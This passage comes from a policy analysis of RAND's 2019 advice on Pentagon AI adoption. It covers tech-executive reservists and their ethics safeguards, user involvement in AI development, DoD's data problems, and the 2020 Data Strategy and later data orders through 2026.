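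The Army gave a fuller answer when it commissioned three more executives in June 2026. In DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), a spokesman said members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests, disclose those interests confidentially, and take annual ethics training. Lawyers review each task members receive, and the law bars members from selecting vendors.

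If the Army enforces these rules, they largely address the charge that an officer could steer a contract to their employer. They are less effective against subtler influence, because an adviser who never sees a bid can still shape generals' ideas about what the Army needs, and the executives gain regular contact with senior leaders.

The safeguards also reduce the program's value. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said that Sankar could not work on AI programs as a reservist but had been very helpful on talent management. Permeability brings in people with current industry experience, who often have financial interests in the same field. RAND included no safeguards against such conflicts of interest in S-4.

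Detachment 201 had commissioned only seven officers by June 2026, all of them senior advisers. A change to the direct commissioning program through which they joined may affect more people. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) reports that the time needed to commission someone fell from more than 18 months to about six. The change mainly speeds up hiring, but it also makes part-time service easier to combine with a civilian career. The Navy planned to commission executives too, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*.

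### Barriers to innovation

Even specialists who joined DoD might find it frustrating to work there. Researchers told Tarraf and colleagues that their projects were short and that the service laboratories lacked flexible money for questions they wanted to pursue. Some had found funding but could not work out which research budget category their work fell under. Some also said that much of their research was neither risky nor innovative. Companies encouraged new ideas by listening to junior employees and giving them small amounts of paid time for their own projects, but DoD's hierarchy made this difficult.

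Slow contracting kept outside ideas away. DoD had set up several offices to work with start-ups, and a legal power called Other Transaction Authority allowed more flexible contracts for some prototypes. Interviewees still thought the department struggled to do business with young companies. One said that even rapid purchasing could take up to two years. Another suggested treating AI like perishable goods, which might spoil before DoD bought them. None of RAND's eleven recommendations would directly change the length of projects, the laboratories' funding or the speed of contracting.

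### Bringing users into development

T-6 addresses another barrier. RAND found that channels between the people who build AI and the people who use it were limited or nonexistent. For enterprise AI, it suggested forming groups of users from fields such as finance or health care to work with developers. For mission-support and operational AI, each service could create an experimental unit to try out new technology, including AI, from whiteboard sketches to late prototypes. The unit would also work out the tactics and procedures for using it. RAND's case study of the offset strategy suggested that involving users early had worked before.

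User feedback is useful for any software, but developers of machine learning systems need it repeatedly because they may have to retrain a model when conditions change. Two interviewees pointed out that each retraining requires testing the system again. Even if a model suited its users at first, it might make different mistakes months later.

Users also know which mistakes matter. If satellite images contain ten missile launchers, one tool might flag five objects, all of them launchers. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, would be 100 percent, but its recall, the share of launchers it finds, would be 50 percent. A second tool might flag 18 objects, nine of them launchers, so its precision would be 50 percent and its recall 90 percent.

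RAND cites congressional testimony by Lisa Porter, a senior Pentagon research official, that commercial search tools favor precision, the share of results that are correct. An analyst looking for launchers would usually prefer a tool that finds more of them but raises more false alarms, provided there was time to check the false alarms. Developers can measure both precision and the share of launchers found, but they need the analyst to tell them how many false alarms are tolerable.

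Operators can report only the failures they encounter, so their feedback cannot show that a system is safe against rare events or an enemy's new tricks. T-6 also fits poorly with S-4, because developers who leave after two to four years take with them much of what they have learned from users. RAND did not explain how an experimental unit would handle this loss, though its academic interviewees suggested a partial remedy when they advised documenting data and methods carefully because project staff change.

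The Defense Innovation Board proposed an earlier check. Before a new pilot began, a team of data scientists, machine-learning specialists, designers and experts in the work itself would spend no more than four to six weeks assessing whether the problem suited AI and whether the organization was ready. Leaders would decide after six months whether to renew or cancel the pilot. T-6 has no comparable point at which DoD would stop a project that users did not want.

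By 2026 the Army had something close to RAND's experimental unit. Miller told DefenseScoop that members of Detachment 201 had spent time with units and helped develop a way of sending software developers to work alongside soldiers. One of the units involved was the 4th Infantry Division, which the outlet calls a de facto testbed for Army technology. Miller's account shows that developers and soldiers were working together, but not how often soldiers' complaints led to changes in a system.

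## Data: RAND's advice and the Data Strategy of 2020

Developers need data to train an AI system and more data to retrain it, but in 2019 DoD often could not supply the data. The teams behind Project Maven and the JAIC's predictive maintenance work found poor or missing data to be a main barrier to progress. Tarraf and colleagues thought data problems would hold back even enterprise AI, the easiest class to field.

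### Five separate problems

Much of the data did not exist in a usable form. DoD had designed its software when storage was scarce, so most applications kept only what they needed immediately. Limited bandwidth made it hard to move sensor data out of the field, and some offices had never digitized their records. Applications often kept totals or other processed results and discarded the raw data, along with context needed for machine learning. Cheap cloud storage, which some interviewees wanted, would help with future data but could not recover what DoD had thrown away.

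Restricted access was another problem. Some staff withheld data to keep power or avoid oversight, and others because they feared a security breach at the office receiving it. Clearances and paperwork delayed people who were entitled to see the data. Knowing the right colleague could shorten the wait, but not reliably.

DoD also ran tens of thousands of software applications, and few of them could exchange data, even within a single field. Senior leaders saw different figures for the same fact from one briefing to the next, which made them less willing to trust any data. DoD's main response was to cut the number of data centers and applications, often from hundreds in one field to a few dozen. This left fewer systems to connect but did not make the data in them easier to understand.

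The fourth problem was missing documentation. In RAND's example, an Army database might record a number of tanks at a facility without explaining whether that meant working tanks, tanks assigned to one unit, or every tank on the site. DoD had no central tool for finding out what data existed, so staff relied on personal contacts for that too.

Finally, when a contractor analyzed or reworked DoD's data, it was often unclear who owned the result. DoD might be unable to keep using the data without that contractor, combine them with other vendors' data, or reuse them internally.

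Interviewees said that leaders and analysts frequently waited "most of a year" for access to the data they needed. They could then spend up to six more months working out what the data meant and how they were structured. These are only impressions, but the two delays are worth separating because faster permission would not shorten the second, which came from poor documentation.

### Collecting, sharing and releasing data

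In S-3, RAND advised DoD to treat data as a critical resource. It said DoD should collect data at every opportunity, curate them (clean, label and document them), share them more widely, and protect them after sharing and during use. RAND welcomed the appointment of DoD's first chief data officer (CDO), Michael Conlin, in August 2018, but thought the whole department's culture had to change. It suggested starting with visible projects, such as the JAIC's pilots, that would show people why data were worth the effort.

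S-3 is sound but vague. Congress had asked for data standards and incentives to share data, but RAND proposed no specific ones. Its interviewees were more specific, noting that congressional pressure over financial audits had somewhat improved the services' financial data. They suggested setting a similar long-term goal for each of DoD's other business functions, with seed money to help.

The company interviews are a reason not to expect too much from central standards. No company described a shortcut to clean data or a centralized fix for incompatible systems. One interviewee thought people talking to each other might deal with varied data better than mandatory processes.

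T-7 concerns researchers outside DoD. In the study's summary, RAND wrote that the CDO "should make" selected data sets available to the AI community. In Chapter Five, it wrote that the CDO "should consider making" them available, but did not explain the difference. The CDO could follow the second version without releasing any data.

RAND had some evidence for releasing data, because companies that had shared data sets reported publications, follow-up studies and partnerships. Building a data set takes a lot of work and earns a researcher little credit, so a free one is attractive. RAND added that the data need not relate to critical missions, but it named no candidate data sets and gave no test for deciding what was safe to release. One academic interviewee called DoD's long-running health records a gold mine that was unavailable elsewhere. Those records show the difficulty, because they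 are valuable to researchers for the same reason they are sensitive. The softer wording in Chapter Five is therefore easier to defend.

### The strategy of October 2020

DoD published its *DoD Data Strategy* (2020) about ten months after the RAND study. David Spirk, by then the chief data officer, had planned to send it to the deputy secretary by 30 September, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense CDO Promises Data Strategy This Month* (2020). The strategy was meant to make DoD "data-centric", which means keeping data separate from any one application so that many tools can use it.

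The strategy had three initial focus areas. The first was joint all-domain operations, which meant using data to coordinate forces on the battlefield. The second was senior leader decision support, which meant replacing static slides with live data. The third was business analytics, which covered budgets, purchasing, inventory, logistics and personnel. DoD particularly emphasized the needs of operational forces, whereas RAND had advised the JAIC to begin with enterprise AI.

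Eight principles applied to all of this work:

- Strategic asset: DoD should manage data as it manages weapons, people and supplies.
- Collective stewardship: data stewards set policy, custodians enforce it, and functional managers look after daily quality.
- Ethics: officials should consider ethics whenever they collect, use or share data.
- Collection: DoD should capture data electronically at the point of creation and keep a record of their origin.
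- Access: staff should share by default, moving from a "need to know" to a "responsibility to provide".
- AI training: DoD should govern training data and the resulting models as valuable assets.
- Fitness for purpose: data should suit their intended use, with as little unintended bias as possible.
- Compliance: systems should automate record-keeping and security as far as possible.

DoD also identified four capabilities that it needed for every goal: architecture (the design of its systems), standards, governance, and talent and culture.

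The right-hand column below illustrates the seven goals, known by the acronym VAULTIS, by extending RAND's tank count example. RAND used the example only to show the effect of missing documentation, and the illustrations in the column do not come from either document.

| Goal | Meaning | The tank count |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Users can locate the data | A planner elsewhere finds the count in a catalog |
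| Accessible | Users can retrieve the data | The planner obtains it without needing a friend at the facility |
| Understandable | Users can recognize content and context | A note explains that the number covers working tanks only |
| Linked | Users can follow connections between data | Each tank has an identifier that leads to its repair history |
| Trustworthy | Users can have confidence in the data | The entry shows who counted the tanks and when |
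| Interoperable | Systems represent the data in the same way | Supply and readiness systems define "working" identically |
| Secure | Unauthorized people cannot use or alter the data | Only cleared staff can see the number |

The goals can conflict. Linked counts from every facility could show how ready the Army was to fight, even if a single facility's count might reveal little. DoD anticipated this kind of problem and told data stewards to check regularly for security risks that arise from combining data.

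### Comparing the two documents

| Subject | RAND (2019) | Data Strategy (2020) | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of data | Critical resource | Strategic asset | Close |
| Collection | At every opportunity | At the point of creation | Close |
| Sharing | More sharing and a new culture | Sharing by default | Close |
| Documentation and interoperability | Serious obstacles | Goals with detailed objectives | Close |
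| Protection | After sharing and during use | At rest, in motion and in use | Close |
| Talent | AI specialists who move in and out of DoD | Training, recruitment and retention of data staff | Partial |
| Governance | CDOs spread standards; more authority over AI | Stewards, a council of CDOs and compliance checks | Partial |
| Metrics | AI road maps with baselines | Common metrics, left to later plans | Partial |
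| Public release | Release selected data, or consider it | Make public data machine-readable | Slight |
| Vendor data rights | A problem without a specific remedy | Absent | RAND only |
| Permeability | A strategic recommendation | Absent | RAND only |
| JAIC authority | More power for the JAIC or another body | Absent | RAND only |
| Data ethics | Outside the study's scope | A guiding principle | Strategy only |
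| Data exchange with coalition partners | Absent from the data advice | An objective | Strategy only |

Some of these entries rest on short passages. DoD wanted its catalogs to record the "ownership" of data. From that, a user would learn whom to ask, but not whether a contract lets DoD reuse data that a vendor has processed. The line on public data concerns the format of data that are already public, so it is not a version of T-7. The JAIC appears once, as a partner in joint operations.

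DoD listed 34 objectives under the seven goals, none with a date or a starting figure. It left the metrics to implementation plans that each part of the department would write, with help from the council of CDOs. RAND had criticized the 2018 AI strategy for much the same omission.

DoD went further than S-3 on enforcement, though. RAND had relied mainly on persuasion and good examples. DoD planned to require compliance with data policies before permitting new systems to operate, and to make compliance a critical factor in whether future warfighting projects kept their funding.

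### Whether RAND influenced the strategy

When the RAND study appeared, DoD's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, called it thorough and thoughtful. Deasy promised to consider it "along with other recent reports" from the National Security Commission on AI and the Defense Innovation Board, according to the government technology outlet MeriTalk. These comments were about fielding AI in general. A JAIC spokesman told the same outlet that DoD and Congress had already reached some of RAND's conclusions.

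DoD was also preparing a data strategy before RAND published its study, and most of that strategy's goals were older. The Net-Centric Data Strategy of 2003 had already called for data to be visible, accessible, understandable, trusted and interoperable. The 2020 strategy added "linked" and "secure" to make the seven VAULTIS goals.

The 2020 strategy does not cite RAND, but this is weak evidence against RAND's influence because officials often use advice without crediting it. The strategy's content is stronger evidence. Its close matches with RAND's advice are mostly ideas DoD had held for years, and it omits RAND's more distinctive proposals, such as releasing data to outside researchers and permeable careers. RAND may have added to the pressure for a strategy, but nothing in the text shows that it shaped the contents.

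DoD had set goals of visible and interoperable data in 2003, yet 16 years later RAND's interviewees described waiting most of a year for access to data. DoD's problem was carrying out the goals, so another list of them was unlikely to be enough.

### From goals to orders

In May 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued a memorandum, "Creating Data Advantage", with five orders known as the data decrees. Among other things, it required DoD's components to maintain catalogs of their data that included the system interfaces and how to get access. It also required them to maximize their rights to use data, which began to address the vendor problem.

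The Department of Defense's *DOD Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) then replaced both the 2018 AI strategy and the 2020 Data Strategy. DoD was moving to a decentralized approach and planned to publish best practices instead of a traditional implementation plan, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon's CDAO Developing Guidance To Implement New AI Strategy*. The DoD Inspector General later found that the CDAO was overdue in producing an implementation plan, though the office completed one before the evaluation ended in November 2024. In a 2024 study of DoD's "data economy", the Defense Innovation Board again addressed vendors, urging the department to secure access and rights to data in its contracts.

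The secretary issued the strongest orders on 9 January 2026 in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (DoD has also used the name "Department of War" since 2025). The strategy required the CDAO to enforce the data decrees and components to hand over their current catalogs within 30 days (Department of War, 2026). The CDAO could now direct the release of any DoD data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Any component that refused a CDAO request had seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering, who could overrule it or take the matter to the deputy secretary.

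This is the kind of "stick" that RAND's interviewees had wanted for the JAIC. For data, it gives the central office some of the directive authority that RAND discussed under S-1. But the seven-day limit applies to refusals of the CDAO's own requests. An analyst elsewhere in DoD would presumably need the CDAO's backing to benefit, and a component might delay without formally refusing. The order also would not shorten the months people spend working out what poorly documented data mean.

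The memorandum also requires managers who buy AI systems to insist on interfaces and documentation good enough for another company to connect its products without the original contractor's help. This makes it easier to change vendors but does not settle who owns data that a vendor has transformed.

### Signs of progress

Three months later the Department of the Air Force (2026), which includes the Space Force, described its own weaknesses in its *Data Strategy*. Poor tagging and cataloging had made most of its data "undiscoverable and inaccessible". Almost five years after the data decrees, it had no self-service catalog for the whole organization. It also reported an "inability to measure data readiness and effectiveness". An organization asking for resources has some reason to stress its problems, but these admissions are unusually direct and closely resemble what RAND heard in 2019.

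The Air Force based its plans partly on a new department-wide data strategy, which it had seen in draft and listed as "pending". DoD does not appear to have released the strategy by early December 2026. The services have gone ahead without it, and the Department of the Navy approved its own data and AI strategy in July.

Advana, DoD's main shared data platform, has had mixed results. Launched in 2021, it gathers data from 437 financial and non-financial systems, according to MeriTalk. That is a substantial achievement for a department whose systems rarely exchanged data. But staff cuts and a pause in development set the platform back, Defense One (2025) reported. In 2026 DoD ordered Advana split into three programs, including a War Data Platform to give AI developers standardized access to data, according to MeriTalk.

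The DoD OIG's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) examined whether the data entering Advana from non-financial systems were reliable. The auditors found missing data-sharing agreements and validation checks, and made 12 recommendations. DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026) reported that sources familiar with the War Data Platform's main integration contract, which Accenture Federal Services won, were uneasy about how the government had handled it.

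In September the platform received a clean outside opinion on its financial controls, which the Department of War called a "meaningful and measurable step forward". The opinion is one of the few published external checks on the platform, and it supports DoD's aim of passing a full financial audit by 2028, but it shows little about whether a developer can find usable sensor data. No published figure shows whether access still takes most of a year, and RAND's estimate was too rough to serve as a baseline.

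The Marine Corps may produce better numbers. Harper (2026) reported in *Marine Corps issues edict on data domains and stewardship* that the Corps divided its data into 26 domains on 2 December 2026 and made a senior official responsible for each. Those officials must appoint data stewards, a role that DoD had promised to fill in 2020. The stewards will track the availability, quality and latency of their data. But latency usually means the technical delay in delivering data, so the new metrics could leave out the months an analyst spends waiting for permission.
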